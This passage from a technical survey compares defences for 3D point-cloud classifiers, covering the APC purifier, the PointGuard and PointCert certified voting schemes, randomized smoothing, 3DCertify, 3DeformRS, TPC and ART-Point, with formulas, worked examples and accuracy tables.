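That check doesn't cover an attacker who knows the update rule and could run the same updates on a copy of the network, then attack the result. Someone who controls part of the stream could also submit objects chosen to teach the classifier wrong labels, a risk that a fixed classifier doesn't have. The correction for overpredicted classes is another weakness because it assumes that all classes are equally common. A delivery robot may see hundreds of cars for every bathtub, and the correction would then push its classifier away from the right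 answer.

### APC: one learned correction per point

A purifier doesn't need a diffusion model. *PWAVEP* (2026) cleans the cloud with spectral graph wavelets, a way of separating coarse structure from fine detail. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, train a small network to undo attacks directly. For an attacked cloud $x'$, the network outputs a movement C for every point, and the purified cloud is

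$$\tilde{x} = x' + C(x')$$

The network computes C by combining features of a point's nearest neighbours with a summary of the whole cloud. It trains on clean objects paired with attacked versions of them. The loss has three parts: the frozen classifier's ordinary loss on the purified cloud, the distance from the purified points to the clean ones, and the difference between the classifier's features for the two clouds.

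Unlike a diffusion model, APC has to be trained on attacks. When Jung and colleagues trained it on a single attack, it averaged 86.2% against that attack and 74.8% against others. They therefore trained the final version on three attacks: the kNN attack, a dropping attack and HiT, which hides its changes in geometrically complex parts of the object.

The table gives average accuracy over eleven attacks on ModelNet40. Hybrid training means training the classifier itself on the same three attacks.

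| Network | No defence | IF-Defense | Hybrid training | APC | APC, clean objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 6.0% | 80.6% | 80.1% | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| PointNet++ | 41.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% | 84.9% | 87.8% |
| DGCNN | 14.6% | 81.4% | 76.7% | 83.4% | 87.4% |

On ScanObjectNN, accuracy over seven attacks averages 76.1% to 82.9% with APC and 42.2% to 50.6% with IF-Defense. Accuracy with IF-Defense is no higher on clean scans, so most of that gap comes from its poor handling of scanned objects.

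APC can also protect a classifier it wasn't trained with, but how well depends on which classifier it was trained with and which it protects. An APC trained with PointNet kept DGCNN's accuracy at 81.5%, about level with IF-Defense. An APC trained with DGCNN or PointNet++ kept PointNet's accuracy at 77.2%, below IF-Defense's 80.6%.

APC's clearest advantage is speed. It purifies an object in 0.002 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for IF-Defense in the same test. Ada3Diff took 0.68 seconds or more on its designers' hardware. Of the purifiers with published times, only APC would be fast enough for most real-time systems.

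APC's robustness is much less certain. Jung and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box, which they call the most challenging setting to defend, but the attacks had access to the classifier and not to APC. The attacks were also not especially strong, since PGD left an undefended PointNet++ with 48.2% accuracy. Jung and colleagues don't compare APC with any diffusion purifier.

APC would be easy to test against an adaptive attack. It is a single small network that makes no random choices, so PGD can differentiate through it almost as easily as through the classifier. The attacker would also have to handle the outlier filter that runs before APC, but the mask used against DUP-Net should work there. DUP-Net's upsampler, PU-Net, was also a learned network that let gradients through, and accuracy with it fell to 0.0% under a direct attack. APC may be more resistant because it was trained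 on adversarial examples, but those examples targeted only the classifier. APC takes 0.002 seconds per object, so it would add roughly a second to a 200-step attack.

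## Guarantees when a limited number of points is changed

PointGuard and PointCert are certified defences, so their guarantees hold against every attack that changes no more than a stated number of points, however far those points move. Both classify many small parts of the cloud separately and return the most common label. An attacker who changes only a few points can't affect every part.

### PointGuard: a vote over random subsets

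Simple random sampling deletes 500 random points, and the classifier labels the single subset that remains. Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, proposed classifying thousands of much smaller subsets, each containing k different points drawn at random, where k is usually 16. Any point-cloud classifier can label the subsets, but networks trained on whole clouds do badly on so few points. Liu and colleagues therefore trained theirs on random subsets, which substantially raised certified accuracy.

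Let y be the most common label over all possible subsets, $p_y$ its share of them, and $p_e$ the share of the runner-up. The attacker modifies r of the n points, which means moving them anywhere. The share of subsets without a modified point is

$$q = \frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \approx \left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)^k$$

These subsets are the same before and after the attack, so their labels can't change. The proof allows for anything in the others. At worst, the classifier labelled all of them y before the attack and gives all of them the runner-up's label afterwards. The share for y then falls by 1 − q, and the runner-up's share rises by the same amount. The prediction is safe if

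$$p_y - p_e > 2(1-q)$$

The largest r that satisfies this condition is the certified perturbation size. It varies between objects because the vote is closer for some than for others.

Suppose an attacker modifies 30 points in a cloud of 1,024. A random point has a 97.1% chance of being unmodified, and a random subset of 16 points has about a 62% chance of containing only unmodified points. The attack can affect the other 38% of subsets, so the top label needs a lead of about 0.76. If "chair" has a share of 0.90 and "stool" has 0.06, the attack can at worst make the shares 0.52 and 0.44, and "chair" still wins. If the shares start at 0.85 and 0.12, they can become 0.47 and 0.50, so the prediction can't be certified against 30 modified points.

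Deleting a point removes every subset that contained it without introducing altered ones, so the lead only has to exceed 1 − q, or 0.38 in this example. When the attacker adds 30 points, all the original subsets remain possible but make up a smaller share of the total, so the lead has to exceed 0.59. A lead of 0.76 also covers any mixture of up to 30 changes. Deleting 10 points and adding 30 counts as 30 changes, because each deletion can be combined with an addition and treated as one modification.

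### Estimating the vote, and the chance of a wrong certificate

A cloud of 1,024 points has about 6 × 10³⁴ subsets of 16 points, so nobody can compute the exact shares. PointGuard estimates them by the Monte Carlo method, which means drawing a random sample, in this case 10,000 subsets. It then replaces the observed shares with cautious bounds. For a label that wins $N_y$ of N votes in a task with c classes, the lower bound is

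$$\underline{p_y} = \mathrm{Beta}\left(\frac{\alpha}{c};\ N_y,\ N-N_y+1\right)$$

where Beta(τ; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability τ. The defender chooses α, the probability that any of the bounds is wrong, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0.0001.

For example, suppose "chair" gets 9,000 of 10,000 votes and "stool" gets 600. With 40 classes, the lower bound for "chair" is about 0.885 and the upper bound for "stool" is about 0.072. The guarantee is based on the gap between these bounds, 0.81, instead of the observed gap of 0.84. Searching over r with this gap gives a certified size of 32 modified points for a 1,024-point cloud.

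This makes PointGuard's guarantee probabilistic. For each object, there is a chance of up to 1 in 10,000 that the certificate is too large. A robot that classified ten objects a second could issue up to 86 wrong certificates a day. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, consider such guarantees insufficient for security-critical systems that classify point clouds frequently. But reducing α from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million would lower the bound for "chair" only from 0.885 to about 0.88.

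The proof applies to the vote over all possible subsets, but the working system only samples them. If an attack leaves the correct label barely ahead, the sample may by chance favour the wrong one. The defender also has to draw the subsets after the attacker has finished changing the cloud, because an attacker who knew the draw in advance could target those subsets.

### Choosing k

A small subset is less likely to contain a modified point, but it is harder to classify. The table shows this trade-off for a cloud of 2,048 points, the size Liu and colleagues used. The last column gives the largest number of modified points that PointGuard could certify against if the classifier labeled every subset correctly.

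| Points per subset (k) | Subsets untouched by 30 modifications | Lead needed | Most points certifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 0.11 | 325 |
| 16 | 79% | 0.42 | 86 |
| 32 | 62% | 0.76 | 43 |
| 64 | 38% | Impossible | 21 |

With k = 64, the lead would have to be greater than 1, so no classifier could be certified against 30 changed points. With k = 4, a small lead is enough, but four points are rarely enough to identify an object. In tests by Liu and colleagues, smaller subsets lowered accuracy on unattacked point clouds, but certified accuracy fell more slowly as more points were changed.

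### PointGuard's results

On ModelNet40, PointGuard with PointNet and k = 16 had 69.7% certified accuracy against an attacker who modifies 30 points. An existing attack with the same limit reduced an ordinary PointNet's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian smoothing had 0% certified accuracy, partly because it certifies against a limit on total movement, which is about 19 when 30 points each cross the whole cube.

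Liu and colleagues also give certified accuracies for deleted points. Each figure is the share of objects that the vote labels correctly by more than the required lead, so results for different attacks fit on one scale:

| Attack on a cloud of 2,048 points | Lead needed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points deleted | 0.33 | 73.4% |
| 30 points modified | 0.42 | 69.7% |
| 100 points deleted | 0.55 | 64.3% |
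| 150 points deleted | 0.71 | 53.5% |

The certified accuracy of 69.7% would not carry over to the more common clouds of 1,024 points. The share of points changed matters more than the count, and 30 points are only 1.5% of a 2,048-point cloud. With 1,024 points, 30 modifications require a lead of 0.76, so certified accuracy would probably be below 53.5%.

Liu and colleagues cite accuracies of 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7% for DUP-Net when an existing attack deletes 50, 100 and 150 points. PointGuard's certified accuracies are only three to four percentage points lower, even though they hold against every possible deletion and DUP-Net's were measured against a single attack.

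Undefended networks sometimes did better under an existing deletion attack than PointGuard's certificates guarantee. Liu and colleagues conclude that existing deletion attacks are too weak. Another possible reason is that the certificates allow for worse damage than deletion can do to a real network.

A recent attack helps show how much protection a guarantee against 30 changed points provides. In *Less Is More*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025) looked for small groups of points whose movements reinforce each other. Their attack fooled undefended networks on every ModelNet40 object by changing 34 of 1,024 points for PointNet, 62 for DGCNN and 52 for a point transformer. That is 3% to 6% of the cloud, compared with 1.5% in PointGuard's main result. But Tang and colleagues also kept the movements small, and an attacker who can put points anywhere may need far fewer. Zhang and colleagues report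 that adding or modifying one point out of 10,000 can substantially lower an undefended network's accuracy.

The clusters of points that Xiang and colleagues added to attack PointNet are harder to certify against. With k = 16, certifying a 1,024-point cloud against one added cluster of 32 points requires a lead of 0.64, which many objects would have. Three clusters add 96 points, and no lead would be large enough to certify against that many, so the defender would need smaller subsets.

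### PointCert: a vote over separate groups

Zhang and colleagues' PointCert removes the randomness. It divides the cloud into m disjoint groups and classifies each one.

PointCert assigns each point to a group by writing its coordinates as text, joining them into one string and applying a hash function, which turns any string into a large whole number. The group number is the remainder when this number is divided by m. If the hash were 8,273 and m were 400, the point would go into group 273. The same coordinates always give the same group. Grouping points by their position in the file would not work, because an attacker can reorder the file without changing the cloud.

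Zhang and colleagues use MD5, a cryptographic hash function whose outputs are spread almost evenly, so the groups are similar in size and few are too small to classify. When they based the hash on the average of a point's coordinates instead, group sizes varied more and certified accuracy fell. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash function, because the proof allows the attacker to choose which groups to damage.

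### Deriving the certificate from the vote counts

Adding or deleting a point changes one group. Modifying a point can change two, because its new coordinates have a new hash, which may move it to a different group. Let τ be the largest number of groups that one change can affect. Then τ is 1 for added or deleted points and 2 for modified points or a mixture of changes.

Each affected group can switch from the winning label y to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two votes. After t changes, the lead may therefore be smaller by 2τt. If $M_l$ is the number of groups with label l, the certified perturbation size is

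$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{M_y - \max_{l \neq y}\left(M_l + \mathbb{1}[y > l]\right)}{2\tau} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. PointCert always settles ties in favour of the label with the lower number, so the term $\mathbb{1}[y > l]$ equals 1 if the rival label would win a tie and 0 otherwise. A random choice between tied labels would make a deterministic proof harder.

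Suppose 310 of 400 groups get the label "chair", 60 get "stool", and the other 30 get other labels, so "chair" leads by 250 votes. If "chair" wins ties, PointCert certifies 250/2 = 125 added or deleted points, or 250/4 = 62 modified points after rounding down. With 62 modifications, the attacker can switch 124 groups from "chair" to "stool", making the vote 186 to 184. One more modification could switch two more groups, and "stool" would win 186 to 184.

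Unlike PointGuard's certificates, these carry no chance of error. The defender counts every vote that the system uses, so there is nothing to estimate.

### What lies behind 79% against 0%

Zhang and colleagues report 79% certified accuracy on ModelNet40 against an attacker who can change up to 50 points in any way. PointGuard had 0% in the same test. Each cloud had 10,000 points, so 50 points are 0.5% of the cloud. The table compares this result with PointGuard's original one.

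| | PointGuard, original test | PointCert |
|---|---|---|
| Points per cloud | 2,048 | 10,000 |
| Points per vote | 16 | About 25 |
| Votes per object | 10,000 | 400 |
| Certified accuracy | 69.7% | 79% |
| Points changed | 30 (1.5%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Most modified points certifiable | 86 (4.2%) | 100 (1.0%) |
| Guarantee | Probabilistic | Deterministic |

PointGuard's 0% follows from the settings. Zhang and colleagues ran it with k = 256 so that the two defences would have matching accuracy without an attack. When an attacker modifies 50 of 10,000 points, only 27% of subsets of that size contain no modified points, so a certificate would require a lead of about 1.45, and the maximum possible lead is 1. With these settings, PointGuard could not have certified any classifier against more than 26 modified points.

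With k = 16, a guarantee against 50 modifications in a 10,000-point cloud requires a lead of 0.15. In the original tests, 73.4% of objects had the right label and a lead above 0.33, so PointGuard's certified accuracy at 50 points might be in the high 70s, close to PointCert's. It could be lower because Zhang and colleagues trained their classifiers on only half of the training set.

When both methods use the same number of points per vote, PointGuard's formula gives a stronger guarantee. With 25 points per vote and a lead of half the votes, PointGuard certifies robustness to 114 modified points out of 10,000, compared with 50 for PointCert.

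Zhang and colleagues also tested smaller subsets. These let PointGuard tolerate more changed points, but when there was no attack, PointGuard with very small subsets was much less accurate than PointCert. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the Monte Carlo bounds, but with 10,000 subsets the bounds shift each label's share of the votes by at most about 0.023, which should matter only when the vote is close. The 79% and 0% results are therefore weak evidence that PointCert protects against more changes than PointGuard does.

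PointCert's clear advantage is that its certificates are always correct, which PointGuard can't easily match. When Zhang and colleagues made PointGuard deterministic by fixing the random seed, its certified accuracy was low. With a fixed seed, a single added point could in the worst case affect every subset, whereas in PointCert it can affect only one group.

### Who trains the classifier: three scenarios

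PointCert has to classify groups of about 25 points, and ordinary classifiers learn from much denser clouds. Zhang and colleagues consider a model provider, who trains the classifier, and a customer, who uses it. They tested three arrangements:

- **Scenario I:** The provider trains an ordinary classifier, and the customer applies it directly to the groups. This gave the lowest certified accuracy.
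- **Scenario II:** The provider divides the training clouds into groups and trains the classifier on those. This gave the highest certified accuracy, including the 79%.
- **Scenario III:** The provider supplies an ordinary classifier, and the customer puts a completion network in front of it. This network turns each sparse group into a fuller cloud before classification. The results were better than in Scenario I but worse than in Scenario II.

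The completion network in Scenario III has to produce clouds that look right and that the classifier can recognise. The customer trains it to minimise

$$L_p + \lambda L_c$$

where $L_p$ is the Chamfer distance between the completed cloud and the original, and $L_c$ is the classification loss on labelled examples. When λ is too small, the classifier mislabels many completed clouds. When it is too large, the shapes become unrealistic. The best results came from a value in between, and the standard setting was 0.0005, with labels for a quarter of the customer's clouds.

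Training this way needs gradients from the provider's classifier. A customer who can only send clouds to the provider and receive scores can train a substitute classifier to imitate those scores and use its gradients instead. In the tests, this worked about as well as full access. A customer with little data can start from a pretrained completion network, which also raised certified accuracy.

Completion does not weaken the guarantee, because the network processes each group separately. An added point may change the network's entire output for the group that contains it, but it can't affect another group's vote.

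### What it means for a certificate to be tight

Liu and colleagues prove that their certificate is tight, meaning it is the largest that can be derived from the vote shares alone. For any larger number of changed points, they construct a classifier with the same vote shares and an attack that makes the top label lose or tie. Zhang and colleagues prove that PointCert's certificate is also tight, given its vote counts.

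Even when a guarantee is tight, the actual network may withstand more changes than the guarantee covers. The proof of tightness uses classifiers that are as bad as the vote allows and switch to the wrong label wherever the proof requires it. A real network may still recognise a chair from 15 correct points and one misplaced point. But one extreme point can change the prediction of a network with maximum pooling, so the worst case is plausible for some subsets.

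A larger certificate would have to use knowledge of the classifier, such as a limit on how much one point can change its output. Liu and colleagues suggest this as future work. Such a certificate would be less general than the two existing proofs, which apply to any classifier, including one whose inner workings the defender can't see.

### What the guarantees cost

The first drawback is lower accuracy without an attack. Liu and colleagues describe PointGuard's loss as slight, but *CloudFort* (2024), which proposes a defence against triggers hidden in training data, calls it often unacceptable in real-world use. PointCert has a similar trade-off. With fewer groups, each group has more points and is easier to classify, but one changed point then affects a larger share of the vote.

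PointGuard's other drawback is the amount of computation it requires. It classifies 10,000 subsets of 16 points each, so PointNet has to process 160,000 points per object, about 78 times as many as in a single cloud of 2,048. *Risk-optimized Outlier Removal for Robust 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) also notes that PointGuard is computationally intensive. Drawing fewer subsets reduces the computation but loosens the bounds on the vote.

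PointCert needs less computation because each point goes through the classifier only once, as part of its group. Zhang and colleagues report less than 0.51 seconds per cloud, which is still slow for real-time use.

PointCert also depends more than PointGuard on a dense cloud. If an attacker deletes 8,000 of 10,000 points, each of PointCert's 400 groups has only five points left on average, whereas PointGuard can still draw full subsets. When Zhang and colleagues ran deletion attacks adapted to each defence, PointGuard was more accurate than PointCert. Neither defence's certificate would apply if thousands of points were modified.

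### Why small movements of every point escape both guarantees

PGD moves nearly every point, and PointGuard and PointCert both count a point as changed however little it moves. If all 1,024 points move by 0.001, every subset in PointGuard contains changed points, and the certificate gives no guarantee. In PointCert, changing a point's coordinates also changes its hash, so the attack moves points between groups.

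The votes might still be correct, because small random parts of a slightly distorted chair still resemble a chair. But neither proof guarantees this, and only an adaptive attack could show how often it happens. The same limit applies to natural variation. Two scans of one chair share almost no exact coordinates, so a certificate for one does not cover the other.

The certificates are better suited to an attacker who can interfere with only part of a scan, for example by adding stray points or hiding a small patch. Even then, the defender needs a reason to believe that the number of changed points stays below the certified limit. A small object beside the target could easily add more than 50 points to a dense scan.

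### Certificates since PointCert

No newer method seems to have replaced PointCert for guarantees against a limited number of changed points. Zhang and colleagues had suggested extending the hashing idea to graphs, and *AGNNCert* (2025) describes GNNCert, which hashes a graph's edges or nodes into subgraphs and then takes a vote.

Most newer work on point clouds limits how far points move rather than how many change. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) measures how far points move after finding the best match between two clouds. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) keeps the vote over groups but certifies a limit on total movement.

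*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) gives guarantees against attacks that change a limited number of parts by a limited amount. The paper tests the method on images and graphs, but the mathematics also applies to point clouds if each point is treated as one part. The defender selects each part with probability p and adds noise only to the selected parts. The defender repeats this many times and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions, as in PointGuard.

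The proof relies on the draws in which every changed part receives noise. When the attacker changes $r$ parts, these make up a share $p^r$ of all draws. For 30 changed points, this share is 74% if $p$ is 0.99 but only 4% if $p$ is 0.9. To cover 30 points, a defender would therefore have to add noise to nearly the whole cloud, which removes most of the benefit of leaving some points alone. The method looks more promising against an attacker who can change only a few points, each by a small amount.

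## Guarantees when every point may move

PointGuard and PointCert guarantee a prediction only when an attack changes a limited number of points, so neither covers an attack that moves every point slightly. Two other kinds of guarantee allow every point to move. One holds when the distance the points move is limited, either in total or along each axis. The other covers rotations, twists and similar deformations, in which a few numbers determine where every point goes.

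### Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. The defender makes many copies of the cloud, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every coordinate of each copy, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. A small attack barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't change the label counts much.

The certified radius R is the total movement (L2) up to which the answer provably stays the same:

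$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate, and p, which must be above one half, is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts p into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 0.23.

The formula assumes the worst case. If 1% of the noisy copies get a wrong label, the worst case is that they all lie beyond a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the original cloud. An attacker who moves the cloud that distance, 0.23, straight towards the boundary reaches it, and half the copies then get the wrong label. After any shorter move, in any direction, most copies still get the right label.

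As with PointGuard, the defender has to estimate p from a sample and use a cautious lower bound. In *TPC*, Chu, Li and Li (2022) draw 1,000 noisy copies for the simplest cases and accept a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.993, so R can't exceed about 2.46σ. Drawing 100,000 copies would raise that limit to about 3.8σ.

### Why the radius can't be compared with a PGD test

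On a 1,024-point cloud, PGD with ε = 0.05 can produce a total movement of about 2.8, twelve times the example's radius of 0.23. That radius covers every attack that moves each coordinate by at most 0.004, but only some of PGD's possible attacks at ε = 0.05.

Certified accuracy at R = 0.23 and robust accuracy at ε = 0.05 therefore measure different things, and neither bounds the other. A smoothed classifier with a small certified radius may still withstand PGD at ε = 0.05. To find out, a tester would have to attack the smoothed classifier's vote, averaging gradients over the noise.

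More noise gives a larger radius, but with 1,000 copies, a radius of 2.8 requires σ of at least 1.1, even if every copy gets the right label. The objects are only about two units wide, so this much noise would leave little of their shape. The per-coordinate limit that follows from a given radius also shrinks as points are added, in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. Chu and colleagues cite a proof that no other kind of smoothing noise avoids this.

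### Certified accuracies under a limit on total movement

Chu and colleagues measured certified accuracy for smoothed PointNets on a fixed random subset of ModelNet40:

| Limit on total movement | 16 points | 64 points | 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74.1% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| 0.10 | 61.9% | 70.8% | 77.3% |

Accuracy rises with the number of points because PointNet recognises denser clouds more reliably, which raises p. But with more points, the same total movement means less movement per point. A total movement of 0.10 spread evenly over 256 points is less than 0.004 per coordinate.

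*3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) reports the average certified radius over the ModelNet40 test objects for full clouds of 1,024 points. It was 0.09 for PointNet, 0.07 for PointNet++, 0.10 for DGCNN and 0.08 for CurveNet, about a thirtieth of the movement allowed in a PGD attack at ε = 0.05. These networks had not been trained on noisy clouds, and such training would probably raise the figures. Xiang and colleagues' original attack needed a total movement of 0.30 on average, so the certificates mostly cover attacks too small to fool a typical network.

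### Putting a diffusion denoiser before the classifier

A classifier that does badly on noisy clouds has a low p and therefore a small radius. The defender can train the classifier on noisy clouds. Alternatively, the defender can clean each noisy copy before classifying it, which is called denoised smoothing. The guarantee still holds because the proof treats the denoiser and the classifier as a single classifier. Diffusion models are a natural choice of denoiser because they learn to remove this kind of noise.

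Nobody seems to have shown whether this improves certified accuracy on point clouds. The first PointDP preprint promised results for the combination, but none appear to have followed.

PointDP would also need a change for the proof to apply. Its encoder computes a code from the attacked cloud before any noise is added, whereas the proof requires everything after the noise to depend only on the noisy copy. The defender could compute the code from the noisy copy instead, though it would then be less accurate.

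A good denoiser could plausibly raise certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1 or 0.2. It can't raise the maximum certified radius of 2.46σ, which applies to any classifier when the defender draws 1,000 copies. A guarantee that covers PGD at ε = 0.05 would still require so much noise that the denoiser would have to generate most of the object from scratch.

### 3DCertify: limits carried through the network

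*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DCertify, which can prove robustness without noise or voting by calculating what the network could output for any permitted change. With ε = 0.01, a coordinate of 0.30 can lie anywhere from 0.29 to 0.31. DeepPoly, an existing verification program, carries such ranges through the network layer by layer. If the correct class must still have the highest score at the end, no permitted change can alter the label. This guarantee is deterministic and applies to the network itself, so classification takes no longer than usual.

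The ranges have to be cautious, and some of the slack builds up on the way. Maximum pooling is a major source of it. Suppose pooling takes the larger of two features, where $x_1$ lies between −1 and 0.25 and $x_2$ lies between 0 and 1. DeepPoly's upper limit for the result y is 1, whatever the value of $x_2$. Lorenz and colleagues derived a limit that depends on the input:

$$y \le 0.25 + 0.75\,x_2$$

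When $x_2$ is 0.2, y can be at most 0.4. Finding such limits for a thousand points at once would take too long, so 3DCertify pools at most ten values at a time and then pools the results.

How the network was trained matters even more. The next table shows clean accuracy and the share of correctly classified objects that 3DCertify could certify at ε = 0.01. Provable training minimises the worst loss that the calculated ranges allow, so the network learns to keep those ranges narrow. The adversarial training used a one-step attack.

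| Training (PointNet, maximum pooling) | 64 points: clean / certified | 256 points: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% / 0.0% | 86.1% / 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% / 22.2% | 85.6% / 3.2% |
| Provable | 77.6% / 91.4% | 79.1% / 84.7% |

After adversarial training, average pooling raised the certified shares to 47.7% and 43.7%, because DeepPoly can represent an average exactly. After provable training, maximum pooling was better on both measures.

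Provable training gives certified accuracies of about 71% and 67% of all objects, while smoothing reached 64.4% and 47.0% under the same limit in Chu and colleagues' tests. With 2,048 points, Lorenz and colleagues certified 94.9% of the correctly classified objects at a clean accuracy of 77.4%, or about 73% of all objects. Provable training is therefore more promising when the limit applies to each coordinate, though it lowers clean accuracy by seven or eight points.

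A budget of 0.01 is a fifth of the usual ε = 0.05, but it was enough for PGD to break DUP-Net. The main restriction is on architecture. Lorenz and colleagues had to remove PointNet's alignment networks, because current verifiers can't calculate useful ranges for them, and they didn't certify more complex networks.

### Deformations with only a few parameters

A 10° rotation moves a point that is 0.5 from the axis by about 0.087. If all 1,024 points were at that distance, the perturbation would have an L2 norm of about 2.8, which is also the maximum for PGD when each coordinate can change by up to ε = 0.05. But the attacker chooses one angle instead of 3,072 coordinates, so a proof has far fewer possibilities to cover.

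The same reasoning applies to other deformations. Shearing slides each point sideways in proportion to its height, twisting turns it about the vertical axis by an angle proportional to its height, and tapering widens or narrows the object with height. A point (x, y, z) tapered by θ moves to

$$\left(x(1+\theta z),\ y(1+\theta z),\ z\right)$$

To certify a rotation, 3DCertify first finds limits on where each point can go. For a point with x = 0.6 and y = 0.3, the new x-coordinate after a rotation by θ is 0.6 cos θ − 0.3 sin θ. When θ is near zero, this is close to the straight line 0.6 − 0.3θ, with θ in radians. For angles up to 10° either way, the true value lies on that line or at most 0.010 below it. DeepPoly then propagates this band through the network. For angles up to only 1° either way, the band is a hundred times thinner, so it helps to split a large range into small pieces and certify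 each one.

3DCertify split the range of rotations into pieces 2° wide. It certified 95.7% of correctly classified 64-point objects for every rotation of up to 60° about the vertical axis, which required 60 pieces. For rotations of up to 5° about each of three axes, it certified 58.7% and required 125 pieces. Extending the three-axis range to 10° would require 1,000, so splitting soon becomes impractical with several parameters.

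The method is slow. When Pérez and colleagues ran it on an ordinary processor, rotation about a single axis took about 13,000 seconds for a range of 1° and 89,000 seconds for 10°, apparently for all 100 test objects in total.

### 3DeformRS: noise on the angle

3DeformRS applies randomized smoothing to the deformation's parameters. To protect against rotation, the defender rotates the cloud by many random angles, classifies every rotated copy and takes the vote. If the angles are uniform between −λ and λ, the answer is safe against any rotation δ with

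$$|\delta| \le \lambda\,(p_A - p_B)$$

where $p_A$ is the share of the winning label and $p_B$ the share of the runner-up. With λ = 30°, $p_A$ = 0.90 and $p_B$ = 0.05, the certified angle is 25.5°. The number of points doesn't appear in the formula. For deformations without a natural maximum, 3DeformRS uses Gaussian noise on the parameters and the corresponding normal-distribution formula.

The method works with any network. The table gives average certified radii on ModelNet40, converted from radians. For three axes, the radius limits the sum of the three angles.

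| Network | Rotation about the vertical axis | Rotation about three axes |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 151° | 12° |
| PointNet++ | 83° | 14° |
| DGCNN | 74° | 15° |
| CurveNet | 44° | 19° |

PointNet leads in the first column because it was the only one of the four trained on random rotations about that axis. That training barely helped once the object could also tilt. On ScanObjectNN, PointNet trained without rotations, and its average radius about the vertical axis was only 17°. When Pérez and colleagues added deformations to the training of PointNet++ and DGCNN, certified accuracy usually rose, and clean accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points.

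In the reported comparison, 3DeformRS certified 100% of correctly classified 1,024-point objects against a 3° rotation, compared with 37.1% for 3DCertify without splitting. With splitting, 3DCertify reached 99% at the same angle, but on 64-point clouds. Its performance on large clouds with splitting is therefore uncertain, although it would certainly be slower. 3DeformRS took about 40 seconds per noise level on the same processor, or about 12 minutes for the maximum of 18 levels tried.

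The faster method gives a weaker guarantee, because its certificates have a 0.1% chance of being wrong and apply to the vote instead of the original network. A robot would have to classify many rotated copies of each object to benefit from them.

### TPC: a different proof for each transformation

TPC handles a deformation according to what happens when it is applied twice. Rotating an object by 10° and then by 20° about the same axis is the same as rotating it by 30°. Twisting and shearing along a fixed axis also add up. For these additive deformations, TPC adds Gaussian noise to their parameters and uses the same formula as for coordinates.

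Rotations about different axes can't be combined by adding their angles, and two taperings in a row don't make another tapering. TPC handles both cases by certifying a grid of deformed clouds. Suppose a 64-point cloud may be tapered by any θ from −0.2 to 0.2. The defender makes nine versions, with θ spaced 0.05 apart, and certifies each against a total movement of 0.1 with ordinary Gaussian smoothing. Every tapering in the range is within 0.1 of one of the nine, so the guarantee covers the whole range. A cloud of 1,024 points moves four times as far under the same tapering, so it would need 33 versions.

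This distinction may also matter for 3DeformRS, whose formula assumes that the attacker's parameters and the random ones add together. They do for rotation about one axis. For three-axis rotation or tapering, however, applying random deformations to an already deformed cloud gives a different distribution from the one in the proof, so the certificates for those cases may not hold exactly.

The next table compares certified accuracy for 64-point PointNets, as a share of all objects. Chu and colleagues converted the 3DCertify figures from Lorenz and colleagues' results. A dash means there is no result.

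| Deformation | Range | 3DCertify | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, vertical axis | ±60° | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Rotation, vertical axis | ±180° | – | 81.3% |
| Rotation, three axes | ±5° each | 49.6% | 69.2% |
| Rotation, any axis | up to 15° | – | 55.5% |
| Shearing | 0.03 | 59.8% | 83.4% |
| Twisting | ±20° | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| Tapering | ±0.2 | 23.9% | 76.5% |

The ±180° result covers every rotation about the vertical axis. TPC also reached 85.4% on that test with CurveNet, a network that 3DCertify has not handled.

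Chu and colleagues highlight the twisting result, but 3DCertify's 20.3% apparently comes from a run without splitting. In the same run, 3DCertify certified 76.1% of correctly classified objects for twists of up to 10°. Splitting the larger range in two would probably have recovered much of the difference. On vertical rotation, where 3DCertify did use splitting, the two methods' results are almost even.

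Chu and colleagues report times of 3 to 11 milliseconds per object. For the grid methods, these probably cover only the smoothed prediction, because a certificate for rotation about any axis can need thousands of grid points, with 10,000 noisy copies at each.

### ART-Point: training against rotations without a proof

In *ART-Point*, Wang, Yang and Tao (2022) used adversarial training against rotation. Their attack computes how the loss changes with each of the three rotation angles, turns the object slightly about the axis with the largest effect, and repeats this for ten steps. Training only on these rotations led to overfitting, so they stored the rotations by class and applied them to other objects of that class, since a rotation that causes one bench to be misclassified often has the same effect on another. To save time, they built this collection once by attacking several networks,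 instead of attacking the network again after each round of training.

The table compares ART-Point with ordinary training on random rotations. All figures are accuracies on ModelNet40.

| Network and training | Upright objects | Random rotation | Rotation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, random rotations | 76.7% | 74.4% | 55.6% |
| PointNet, ART-Point | 85.5% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| DGCNN, random rotations | 87.6% | 85.7% | 65.6% |
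| DGCNN, ART-Point | 91.3% | 90.5% | 91.5% |

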